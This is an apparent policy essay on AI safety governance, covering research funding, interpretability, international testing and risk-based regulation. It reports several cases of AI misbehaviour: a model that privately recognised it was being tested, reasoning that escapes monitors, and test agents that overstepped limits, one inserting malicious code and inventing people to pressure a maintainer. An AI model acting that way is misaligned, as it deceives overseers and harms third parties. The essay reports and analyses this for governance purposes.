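Companies may spend too little on closing these gaps because they pay the full cost of a new safety method and get only part of the benefit. Suppose a way to detect deception in models costs $10 million to develop and would save each of six developers $3 million. Together they would save $18 million, but none would fund the work alone. Users who avoid harm would also benefit without paying. A government can fund the work from taxes, and several governments can share the cost, since an accident in one country can hurt people in another.

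Singapore's documents make only part of this argument, mainly that safety research lags behind commercial development. Bengio and colleagues add that some safety research is an "area of mutual interest", which rivals can share with little harm to themselves, as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. But a company has little commercial reason to pay for a method that gives it little advantage over its rivals.

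Companies have some reasons to fund safety research, and in 2024 they did most alignment research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pointed out that businesses avoid AI in some high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour. A developer that solved this could sell to those businesses. Public money would therefore do the most good on work that produces little to sell, such as testing safeguards in Khmer or making open-weight models harder to misuse. This supports the 2023 paper's call for research centres in Asia as well as in the US and Europe.

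### Two kinds of alignment research

The 2024 framework divides the research into making models better aligned ("forward alignment") and checking their alignment after training ("backward alignment").

Its example of forward alignment is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. People write a set of principles, and an AI model uses them to judge which of two answers is better. Developers then train another model on many of these judgements. Anthropic's version is called Constitutional AI. The method is faster than asking people to make every comparison, and it may help them supervise models whose work they cannot easily check. However, if the judging model doesn't know about warfarin either, it will make the same mistake in every comparison that involves the drug.

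Backward alignment includes tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help in the case of a model. It also includes mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's neural network to find what causes its behaviour. If this worked well, an investigator could discover why a chatbot failed to warn a patient, instead of inferring the reason from hundreds of its answers.

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how the parts interact, but this has proved difficult. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

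Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how one such tool works:

1. Researchers record an activation, a list of numbers that represents part of a model's internal state.
2. One language model describes the activation in words.
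3. A second language model tries to rebuild the numbers from that description alone.
4. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

If the second model can rebuild the numbers from a description, the description must carry information about them. But the training does not directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, which a tester reading only the model's answers would miss.

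Anthropic now uses interpretability tools in some of the monitors it runs on its models, but Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence. They are becoming more necessary because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its written reasoning may miss more. Interpretability can help a developer investigate a suspicious model, but it cannot yet establish that a clinic's chatbot is safe.

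### International research and testing

The 2024 framework called for governments and researchers to map the field and agree on priorities. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments met in Singapore to do this (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2025). They came from 11 countries (*Strengthening global AI Safety*). The Singapore Consensus grouped research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release.

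A second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew participants from 13 countries. Contributors to the new report included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, so the agenda has support from people at competing companies in both the US and China. They added a fourth area, societal resilience, because a growing number of accidents and cases of misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. They also prioritised open-weight models, which they estimated to be only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs.

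Government institutes have been developing shared tests through an international network formed in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The network ran its first joint exercise that month. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, described in the same department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), examined agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

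The institutes meant these exercises to improve the tests and did not use them to approve or block models. Shared methods are still useful, because two governments that test the same agent differently cannot tell whether their results conflict.

In December 2025 the network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that its mandate changed too. The American member, CAISI, is part of NIST. In February, NIST (2026) stated that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for good measurement science. Members can do both when they agree on what to measure, but the two could conflict if a shared test made one country's leading models look bad.

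### How much governments spend

The only amount the 2024 framework gives for public research funding is the initial S$50 million that IMDA and Singapore's National Research Foundation invested in the Digital Trust Centre, which opened in June 2022. The centre also studies other trust technologies, so only part of the money is for AI. At 2022 exchange rates, the whole sum would have covered less than four months of Character.AI's computing costs in 2025, and Character.AI was far smaller than the leading developers. Britain's fund for new assurance methods is smaller, at £11 million.

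Bengio and colleagues report that AI investment in 2026 was on course to exceed the GDP of one of the world's 30 largest economies. They want more public and private money for safety research, but their report is a scientific agenda and does not commit anyone to provide it.

Governments can get more from small budgets by working with companies, which have the models and the computers. Lee (2026) reports in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* that the two agreed in June 2026 to explore ways to test the safety and security of the most advanced models. This could give Singapore expertise it would struggle to buy. But Microsoft also sells AI, so Singapore should make sure it can publish results the company dislikes.

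### Is more research a "no-regrets" move?

A no-regrets move is worth making however the future turns out. The 2023 paper used the phrase for developing standard evaluation measures and tools, and the 2024 framework applied it to investment in safety research generally. More safety research is probably worth paying for, but the later claim is too strong because some of this research has costs that governments could regret.

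One objection is that safety research can speed up the development or spread of AI. The clearest example is RLHF, which made models less toxic but also better at following instructions, and so helped turn them into popular products. Bengio and colleagues consider concerns about reliability and security a leading obstacle to the use of AI agents, so solving these problems would bring more agents into use. Wider use is welcome if the agents are safe enough, but research could remove common faults and leave rare ones. A clinic that saw fewer mistakes might then let its chatbot handle riskier questions. Governments can reduce this danger by funding ways to find faults as well as to improve models.

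Safety tests can also cause harm directly. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that models attacked real people and organisations during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had given agents a cybersecurity challenge and internet access, and had switched off some safeguards to see what the agents could do. Zhang (2026), in *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为*, reports that agents took 19 actions clearly outside the test's limits across 10 of the 122 test runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

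In the worst incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer noticed and refused. The institute found no real-world damage, and Anthropic and OpenAI said the test conditions did not reflect normal use of their models. Those conditions are a good reason not to assume that a clinic's agent would behave this way, but they do not excuse exposing a volunteer programmer to the experiment. The institute concluded that testers should restrict agents' internet access and monitor them in real time to block harmful actions.

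Another objection is that governments may fund research instead of setting limits. The 2023 paper argues that regulation can't be effective until technical tools and standards are ready, and advises caution about strict rules in the meantime. This is reasonable where nobody knows how to measure compliance, but it is a poor reason to wait where methods already exist. Bengio and colleagues find that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. For example, they consider the science of preventing AI-generated sexual abuse images comparatively mature, and see the main obstacles as a lack of common standards, limited adoption and safeguards that are too easy to remove. More research would help make safeguards harder to remove, but a government could require companies to use the methods they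 already have.

Companies may also keep their research results to themselves. Anthropic has shared some of its work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and versions of their tool for popular open models, and Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page links to a dataset for independent researchers. But Anthropic decides what to publish, and outsiders cannot use the tool on Claude unless the company gives them access to Claude's internal activity. When governments fund a company's research, they should require it to publish its methods and failed results, except where publication would help attackers. They should also pay for secure access so that outsiders can check the findings on the company's own models.

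### What public benefit includes

The 2024 framework covers public benefit under four headings: access to technology, public services, the workforce and sustainability. The table lists literacy separately, although the framework puts it under access.

| Area | What the framework recommends | Who would mainly act |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Design applications around people's needs; give small firms tools and training | Governments and industry |
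| Literacy | Teach people to use chatbots safely, recognise deepfakes and avoid treating AI as human | Governments, with companies and communities |
| Public services | Share data responsibly between agencies; provide computing power | Governments, with help from developers |
| Workforce | Redesign jobs and train workers | Employers, governments and educational institutions |
| Energy | Measure AI's carbon footprint; develop efficient hardware; use greener data centres | Developers, equipment makers and data centres |

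Most of this is beyond the control of any one product's maker. Energy is the main exception, because a developer can measure the electricity it uses to train a model, and a deployer can choose a smaller model when one is good enough.

Some recommendations could create new risks. If a hospital and a welfare agency share records, a government chatbot might save a patient from filling in the same form twice, but a fault in the chatbot could also expose more of her personal information. The workforce recommendations rely on training to counter the effects of automation. They do not cover support for people who lose their jobs anyway, such as a 60-year-old call centre worker who completes a course and still cannot find work.

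### Does public benefit belong in a trust framework?

The best argument for including public benefit in a trust framework is that people have good reason to ask who gains from a system before they rely on it. Suppose two clinics save money by using the same chatbot. One spends the savings on another nurse, while the other dismisses its nurses. A patient has more reason to be wary at the second clinic, which saves money by steering her to the chatbot even when she needs a person. The philosopher Russell Hardin argued that trust depends on believing that the other party has a reason to take your interests seriously, and how a clinic uses its savings is evidence of whether it has such a reason.

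However, much of the public-good dimension provides no evidence that AI is trustworthy. A greener data centre does not make a chatbot's medical advice more reliable, and a training scheme for accountants does not show whether a clinic will protect its patients. These policies may be worthwhile, but governments should not present them as such evidence. Help for small firms can even lower trustworthiness if it encourages them to adopt systems they cannot supervise.

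There is a stronger case for including literacy in the framework, because it can help people decide when to rely on a chatbot and when to ask a pharmacist. There is also a stronger case for having governments measure how AI affects end-users, which the 2023 paper recommended but the 2024 chapter on public good leaves out. Without such measurements, a government can count the clinics that have adopted a chatbot but can't tell whether their patients are better off.

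### One agency, three roles

IMDA is an economic developer and a regulator, and it also calls itself a "social leveller" that makes sure nobody is left behind. It argues that these three roles let it consider AI governance together with its effects on the economy and society. There is some truth in this, since an agency that helps companies adopt AI can learn about their problems early and has a reason to solve them.

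The roles conflict when a safeguard would slow adoption and few people would notice its absence. Suppose IMDA had helped 500 small clinics adopt a chatbot, and a tester then found that the chatbot missed one dangerous drug combination in 50. A public warning would protect patients, but it would embarrass the agency and might persuade clinics to drop the product. A separate regulator would have less to lose by issuing the warning.

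The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics said it was too lenient with the industry, and in 1974 Congress passed a law that abolished the commission and gave its regulatory role to a new agency.

Singapore is much smaller, and splitting IMDA could leave two agencies competing for the same few AI experts. Singapore could instead keep the experts in one agency and give decisions about warnings, investigations and tester accreditation to a panel that has no adoption targets and publishes its reasons.

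## What "risk-based" means and whether it is justified

Singapore and larger countries alike have too few AI experts to examine every chatbot closely, so somebody has to decide how strict each system's safeguards should be. Many governments favour a "risk-based" approach, with stricter safeguards where harm is more likely or more severe, but the EU, NIST and Singapore use the phrase for quite different arrangements.

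### Likelihood times severity

The risk of one kind of harm is its probability multiplied by its severity. If a system can cause several kinds of harm, its total risk is the sum:

risk = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

In this formula, p is the probability of a harm in a given year, or the expected number of cases that year if it can happen more than once, and s is the loss from each case. Multiplying p by s gives the expected loss, which is the average yearly loss across many years or many similar systems.

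The two tools in this table are invented. One summarises meetings for an office, and the other answers patients' questions about medicines.

| | Summariser | Medical tool |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a year | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Errors a year | 400 | 100 |
| Share of errors that nobody notices | 5% | 20% |
| Unnoticed errors a year | 20 | 20 |
| Cost of each unnoticed error | $50 | $50,000 |
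| Expected loss a year | $1,000 | $1 million |

The medical tool makes a quarter as many errors as the other tool but poses 1,000 times the risk. Each tool has 20 unnoticed errors a year, so the difference in risk comes entirely from severity. A regulator who compared only error rates would focus on the less risky tool.

The formula is much less useful for rare disasters. Suppose an AI system could cause $10 billion of harm, and experts put the yearly probability between one in a million and one in a thousand. The expected loss is between $10,000 and $10 million a year. The low figure is a hundredth of the medical tool's risk and the high figure is ten times as much, so a regulator could not tell which risk was bigger.

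### The EU's four tiers

The EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. The European Commission describes four levels:

| Tier | Examples | What the Act requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; "nudification" apps | A ban | February 2025 for eight practices; December 2026 for nudification and child sexual abuse material |
| High risk | Sorting job applications; credit scoring; robot-assisted surgery | Risk assessment, good data, activity logs, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security | 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
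| Transparency risk | Chatbots; deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, or labelling the content | August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters; video games | Nothing new | None |

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would apply the duties. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much.

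Medical devices are among the products with the 2028 date, according to The National Law Review. If the hypothetical medical tool counted as a device that an outside body must assess, its vendor would have longer to prepare than the maker of a program that sorts CVs. Existing medical device law would still apply in the meantime. The vendor could also launch the tool before the deadline and keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as it did not significantly change the design. The extra time and the exemption do not reflect a lower risk, since the tool would injure as many patients in 2027 as in 2029.

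The same regulation narrowed the high-risk tier, which includes some AI systems because they are "safety components" of a product. Legislators feared that the old definition of that term covered more systems than the risks justified. Under the new definition, a system that only adds convenience or improves performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property.

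### Thresholds for models

Sorting by use does not work for a model that other companies can build into thousands of applications. The EU therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this stricter group if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it.

The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (Article 51, on ai-act-law.eu). A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, and the total is called training compute. The provider can contest the classification by showing that the model's actual capabilities do not pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge.

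These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

In the US, President Biden's now-revoked executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 uses the same figure. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that neither the EU's threshold nor Biden's accounted for the computing power a model uses after training, when it answers questions.

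Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, which is itself a rough guide to how much harm the model could cause. It does not measure the likelihood or severity of that harm. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test.

### An organisation's own assessment

NIST and Singapore mostly leave the assessment to each organisation. Singapore's guidelines vary with an organisation's risk profile, and sector regulators can add to them. Both frameworks are voluntary, so neither has a compliance date.

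*Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) treats NIST's framework as a form of enterprise risk management, in which organisations manage threats to their own goals. The threat to a company can be much smaller than the threat to the public. For example, if the medical tool caused $1 million of harm to patients a year but only one in ten injured patients won compensation, its vendor would pay about $100,000 a year in claims. A risk assessment of this kind protects patients only if the vendor also counts the harm it will never pay for.

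### Acceptable risk

Safeguards rarely remove all risk. What remains is the residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable.

Suppose the clinic that uses the medical tool could pay a pharmacist $200,000 a year to check the tool's answers, which would reduce unnoticed errors from 20 a year to five and prevent $750,000 of harm. A second check would cost $400,000 and prevent four of the remaining five errors, or $200,000 of harm. By expected loss alone, the clinic should pay for the first check but not the second, and accept that the tool will injure about five patients a year.

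That conclusion depends on valuing an injury at $50,000. At $150,000, the second check would prevent $600,000 of harm and would be worth buying. Choosing the figure is partly a moral judgement, although it looks like a technical detail.

Kaminski warns that risk regulation often hides policy decisions. For example, when American regulators used animal studies to judge the danger of chemicals in food, they applied a factor of 100 to convert the results to people. That number was a policy choice about how cautious to be, although it looked scientific. NIST does not set a level of acceptable risk, and the draft AI Act that Kaminski examined left many details to private standards bodies. A company that calls a risk acceptable should at least publish the values it used and state who bears the remaining harm.

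### The argument from proportionality

The case for a risk-based approach has five premises:

1. Safeguards cost money and time, and they can delay useful products.
2. Regulators and companies cannot examine every system closely.
3. AI systems differ widely in risk.
4. People can tell in advance, at least roughly, which systems are riskier.
5. A given safeguard usually prevents more harm where the risk is higher.

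It follows that safeguards should be stricter where the risk is higher.

The first three premises are hard to dispute. A $5,000 audit would cost five times the summariser's yearly risk, but only 0.5% of the medical tool's. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the EU gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

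The fifth premise is true only if the safeguard works. Reducing the medical tool's risk by 10% would prevent $100,000 of harm, which is 100 times the most that any safeguard on the summariser could prevent. But paperwork that did not change the answers would be wasted on either tool. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* argues similarly that a rule has to target the place where the risk arises. The medical tool's risk arises from unnoticed mistakes about dangerous medicines, which a pharmacist can catch. A more accurate conclusion is that expensive safeguards should go where they prevent the most harm for their cost.

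Most objections concern the fourth premise, because regulators may sort systems badly. Another objection is that they should not sort systems by expected loss.

### Models with no fixed use

A regulator cannot easily rate a system by its use if people can use it for almost anything. The summariser and the medical tool might run on the same model. An office worker could also paste a leaflet about warfarin into the summariser and ask what dose to take. If one in 1,000 of the summariser's unnoticed errors were a $50,000 medical mistake, its total risk would roughly double.

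*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) describes a disagreement over how much this should change the law. One group wants new laws and institutions for generative AI, and another prefers to adapt existing ones. The two approaches can be combined. Medical regulators already know how to assess a tool that gives advice about medicines, while only the developer can test the underlying model for dangers common to all its uses. The EU divides regulation this way, with tiers for applications and thresholds for models.

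The EU's new ban on AI-generated intimate images suggests a way to cover uses that nobody declared. The ban applies to systems built to make such images, and also to general image generators if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Regulators could judge other systems by their foreseeable uses too. Otherwise, the vendor of the medical tool might avoid stricter rules by calling it "general health information", even if its own records included daily questions from patients about doses.

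This answers most of the objection. But although a provider can foresee that people will ask a chatbot about medicines, it cannot foresee everything they will ask it to do, so it also has to monitor how people use the system after release.

### Unknown probabilities

A company can estimate error rates for the summariser and the medical tool from tests and records, but it has no such records for a disaster that has never happened. Kaminski points out that complex systems tend to produce many small failures and a few enormous ones, so past experience is a poor guide to the average harm.

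For example, a $10 billion disaster with a yearly probability of one in 10,000 has an expected loss of $1 million a year, the same as the medical tool's. Over 50 years, the medical tool would injure about 1,000 patients, while the disaster would have a 99.5% chance of never happening. A regulator who looked only at past incidents would conclude that the second system was safe.

An exact probability is not always necessary, however. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of the disaster whose probability lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. It would reduce the expected annual loss by between $5,000 and $5 million. If it cost $1,000 a year, it would be worth buying even at the lowest probability. If it cost $100,000 a year, it would be worth buying whenever the probability was above one in 50,000. Experts who cannot agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether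 it is above one in 50,000.

People may also reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe. Homeowners do this when they buy fire insurance, because losing a house would hurt them far more than paying the premiums. A government could reason the same way about a harm that no country could easily recover from. This reasoning is close to the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act against serious harm before they have proof of cause and effect. Kaminski notes that American regulators already take a precautionary approach to new medicines and nuclear reactors.

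The objection is much stronger against letting developers assess catastrophic risks for themselves. Kolt (2024) argues that AI companies are under pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. A company worth $1 billion that causes $10 billion of damage would bear at most a tenth of the loss. An organisation's own assessment may be good enough for the summariser, but somebody outside the company should decide how much safety is enough when a disaster is possible.

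### Rights and averages

Expected loss adds up harm across everyone, so it can hide who suffers. Suppose 10% of the medical tool's uses are in Tamil, but these account for half of its 20 unnoticed errors. Tamil speakers then face nine times the error rate of other users, although the total expected loss is still $1 million. The vendor could halve that total by removing every error in the other languages, without helping Tamil speakers.

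Kaminski accepts that thinking about risk can explain an accident better than blaming one person. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona, and prosecutors charged the car's human safety operator. But Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one and switched off Volvo's automatic braking. Volvo's tests indicated that this braking would have prevented the crash 17 times out of 20. A company that studied the whole system could have fixed these faults before anyone died.

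Kaminski argues that the same way of thinking has drawbacks. It accepts some deaths in exchange for a useful technology, and it usually assumes that people will use the technology once its makers have fixed it. It works poorly for losses of privacy or dignity, which have no obvious price. Fairness is also difficult to measure because people disagree about whether it means treating everyone identically or taking account of existing disadvantages. Risk regulation also often provides no compensation for people it fails to protect.

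One reply is that a risk-based law can include limits that benefits do not override, as the EU's bans do. A company cannot defend a prohibited social scoring system by showing that it saves more money than it costs. Legislators described the new ban on intimate images as proportionate, but they were judging its effect on free expression and business, not weighing the victims' dignity against app makers' profits.

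The reply works only for practices on the banned list. Unequal error rates in a medical tool are not on it, and a vendor following a risk-based framework could report the total without mentioning the gap. Regulators should therefore require vendors to report results for separate groups and limit how far those results may differ. Because of this objection, expected loss should not be the only test, but regulators would still need it to decide which lawful systems to inspect first.

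### Stale and gamed thresholds

The EU's compute threshold will go out of date faster than the rest of its approach. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a certain level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today would fall below the EU's threshold in about two years at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest.

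Developers have also been training larger models, which creates the opposite problem. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models could pass the EU's threshold within months. The threshold dates from 2023, so it can now cover models that are no longer exceptional while missing efficient ones that are more capable.

People disagree about which way to move the threshold because they want it to do different things. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. *The Closing Window* argues that a threshold must come down if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute. Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to cover only the few most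 advanced models, but it has to fall if the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of danger.

The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April the Commission had not committed to a change.

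Thresholds based on money also become outdated. Some American bills covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) points out that as computing gets cheaper, a model could exceed the first threshold but cost too little to be covered.

Developers can also stay below a threshold deliberately. Ansari lists four methods that other researchers have identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute after training. With the last method, a developer might train a model with 10²⁴ operations, then let it try each problem many times to get results that would otherwise take 10²⁶. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. It also quotes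 the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Tiers based on use have a similar weakness. Kaminski warns of "cliff effects", where a small difference between two systems leads to a large difference in the duties that apply to them. This gives a vendor a strong reason to describe its product as just below the threshold.

In response, Ansari proposes keeping compute thresholds as a first screen and adding other checks. This is reasonable, because compute is easy to estimate and a regulator with 36 evaluators cannot test every model. The Commission can already designate a model that falls below the threshold, and a provider above it can argue that its model is harmless. But both procedures take staff time, and the Commission can only designate a model it has noticed. A fixed date each year for reviewing the threshold would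 help, as would a duty to report large increases in the compute a model uses after release. Without such changes, the objection is a good reason not to rely on training compute.

### The medical tool under three approaches

A rights-based law starts from what each person is owed, even if the total harm is small. Uniform minimum duties apply to every system regardless of its use. The table applies simplified versions of both approaches to the medical tool, alongside the risk-based approach.

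| Approach | What the vendor or clinic must do | What an injured patient gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based | Assess the tool, test it thoroughly and arrange human oversight, because errors are costly | Fewer injuries overall, but often no compensation | Totals can hide unequal or unmeasured harm |
| Rights-based | Tell patients about the AI, treat them equally, let them ask for a human and answer their complaints | A claim of her own, even if the tool is safe on average | She must often discover the harm and act on it herself |
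| Uniform minimum duties | Run basic tests, publish known limits and provide a way to report problems | Basic information and somewhere to complain | Too light for this tool, or too heavy for the summariser |

The rights-based approach would serve the Tamil-speaking patients best, since they could object to unequal treatment without proving that it raised total harm. It would do less for a patient who never learned that the tool made a mistake, and the tool's most harmful errors are the ones nobody notices. The risk-based approach can prevent those errors because it doesn't depend on a complaint.

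Uniform duties have the advantage of applying even if the tool is misclassified. A vendor that called it "general health information" would still have to test it and publish its limits. But a duty that applies to everyone has to be cheap. Basic checks that cost $200 a year could be worthwhile even for the summariser, but at $5,000 they would not be, and politicians would probably come under pressure to weaken them. This happened to the AI Act's duty on staff training, which originally required all providers and deployers to ensure that staff understood AI well enough. The 2026 amendments require them only to support that understanding, partly because of the burden on small companies.

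The three approaches are compatible, and the EU already combines them to some extent. Its data protection law gives individuals rights and requires organisations to assess risks, as Kaminski notes. For the medical tool, the best arrangement would combine cheap minimum duties from the first day, a right to equal treatment and compensation that the vendor cannot trade away, and expensive checks in proportion to the harm they would prevent. The AI Verify Foundation's 2024 framework recommends baseline safety measures and suggests ways to compensate victims, but gives the patient no right to either.

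## The case for and against building safeguards step by step

Governments have to decide when to introduce safeguards as well as how strict to make them. In 2023, IMDA and Aicadium advised them to add safeguards gradually. Both rule-making and the adoption of AI systems can be gradual. In incremental rule-making, a government starts with guidance or a few rules and adds more as it learns. In incremental adoption, an organisation lets a few people use a system and widens access if the results are good.

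A technology can be released gradually without its safeguards being built gradually, and the reverse is also possible. Medicines regulators have strict rules in place before a trial begins, and those rules require a drug company to test a new medicine on a few dozen people before testing it on thousands. By contrast, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, by one widely quoted estimate, when few governments had rules for generative AI.

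### Singapore's reasons for adding rules gradually

In their 2023 paper, IMDA and Aicadium gave three reasons for caution about new regulation. The main one was that rules cannot work until governments have enough skilled staff and the technical tools and standards exist. A law against unsafe medical advice from chatbots would achieve little if no inspector knew how to test for it. The EU's experience supports this, since it postponed its duties for high-risk systems partly because the standards were late. But companies have less reason to build testing tools if no law will ever require tests. Legislators can address this by passing a testing requirement that takes effect later.

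The second reason was that existing laws may be enough, perhaps with some updating. Medical device and data protection laws already cover much of what could go wrong with the clinic's chatbot. But older laws can miss new kinds of events, as they did when one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal.

The paper also warned that overly restrictive rules on open models could stifle innovation by limiting collaboration and access. That would be a real loss, especially for small developers. However, a developer cannot recall published weights, so a government that waits to learn from experience with open models may learn too late to act.

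Singapore still takes this approach. According to *Singapore sets AI-specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules* (Chng, 2026), the country chose not to add another layer of regulation when it issued its guidelines on personal data and chatbots in July 2026. Companies can decide how to notify people about AI training, for instance in an app or on a web page.

Some companies also favour gradual rules. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, called on governments to agree on safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as AI becomes more capable. Campaign groups are less patient. In a September letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and others asked for mandatory standards that the government sets and enforces, arguing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech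 companies will allow them to".

These positions are partly compatible, because a binding rule can also be a first step. A legislature could require developers to report break-ins this year and add testing duties next year. The two sides mostly disagree about who decides when the next step is due, and the campaigners have good reason not to leave that decision to the companies.

### Muddling through and the dilemma of control

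The idea of making policy in small steps predates generative AI. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials cannot rank all their goals and compare every possible policy, as textbooks prescribe, because they lack the information and disagree about values. In practice, they compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, try one and correct its mistakes.

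Lindblom thought making policy in small steps was usually sensible, partly because people who disagree about goals can still agree on a particular step. For example, two officials might disagree about whether AI threatens humanity but still both want chatbots to have a complaints channel.

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, replied in 1964 that small steps are enough only when current policy is already roughly satisfactory and both the problem and the means of dealing with it change slowly. Generative AI, unlike parking rules, does not meet these conditions, because in three years the problem grew from chatbots that invented court cases to agents that broke into other organisations' computers.

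The British academic David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. A clinic can easily switch off its chatbot in the first month, but after five years it may have closed its telephone advice line and lost the nurses who ran it.

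Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer options whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to correct. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. His argument supports small steps only if each one can be reversed, so the clinic should keep its advice line open until it has good evidence about the chatbot.

### Pilots, sandboxes and staged release

Organisations can adopt a system gradually in several ways. A pilot is a limited trial by the organisation that wants to use the system. The clinic could offer its chatbot to 50 patients while a nurse reads every reply. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supports or supervises experiments and sometimes relaxes a rule for the participants.

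In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over about nine months, starting with the smallest, so that it could watch for misuse before publishing each larger one. This allowed it to hold back a larger version if necessary, though it could not recall versions people had already downloaded.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, offers two kinds of trial. FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* explains that its Supercharged Sandbox gives firms computing power, artificial data and technical help while they are still experimenting. AI Live Testing comes later and involves real customers. To qualify, a firm needs a well-developed prototype, some test results, a list of the risks and a plan to launch within months. Live testing then has three phases:

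1. The firm discusses the system and its main risks with the FCA and its technical partner, Advai.
2. The FCA and Advai assess whether the firm's planned tests, controls and monitoring address those risks.
3. The firm runs the system with customers and monitors it, and they evaluate the findings together.

Live testing takes about six months for each group of firms. The FCA can suspend a firm at any time and may waive or modify a rule where appropriate. It says live testing is not an audit or a certification.

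Digital Watch's *UK regulator selects firms for second cohort of AI testing programme* reports that a second group of eight firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, began testing in April 2026. Their projects include investment decision support and AI agents that make payments. The FCA had planned to publish an evaluation towards the end of 2026, but QA Financial says publication is now due in the first quarter of 2027.

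Good results in that evaluation may not apply to careless firms, because the FCA picks firms whose systems are already mature. The FCA also has a reason to count a launch as a success in itself, because it created the programme partly to get firms out of "perpetual pilots" and prefers projects that could help the British economy. More useful measures would be how many customers the systems harmed and how quickly the firms noticed.

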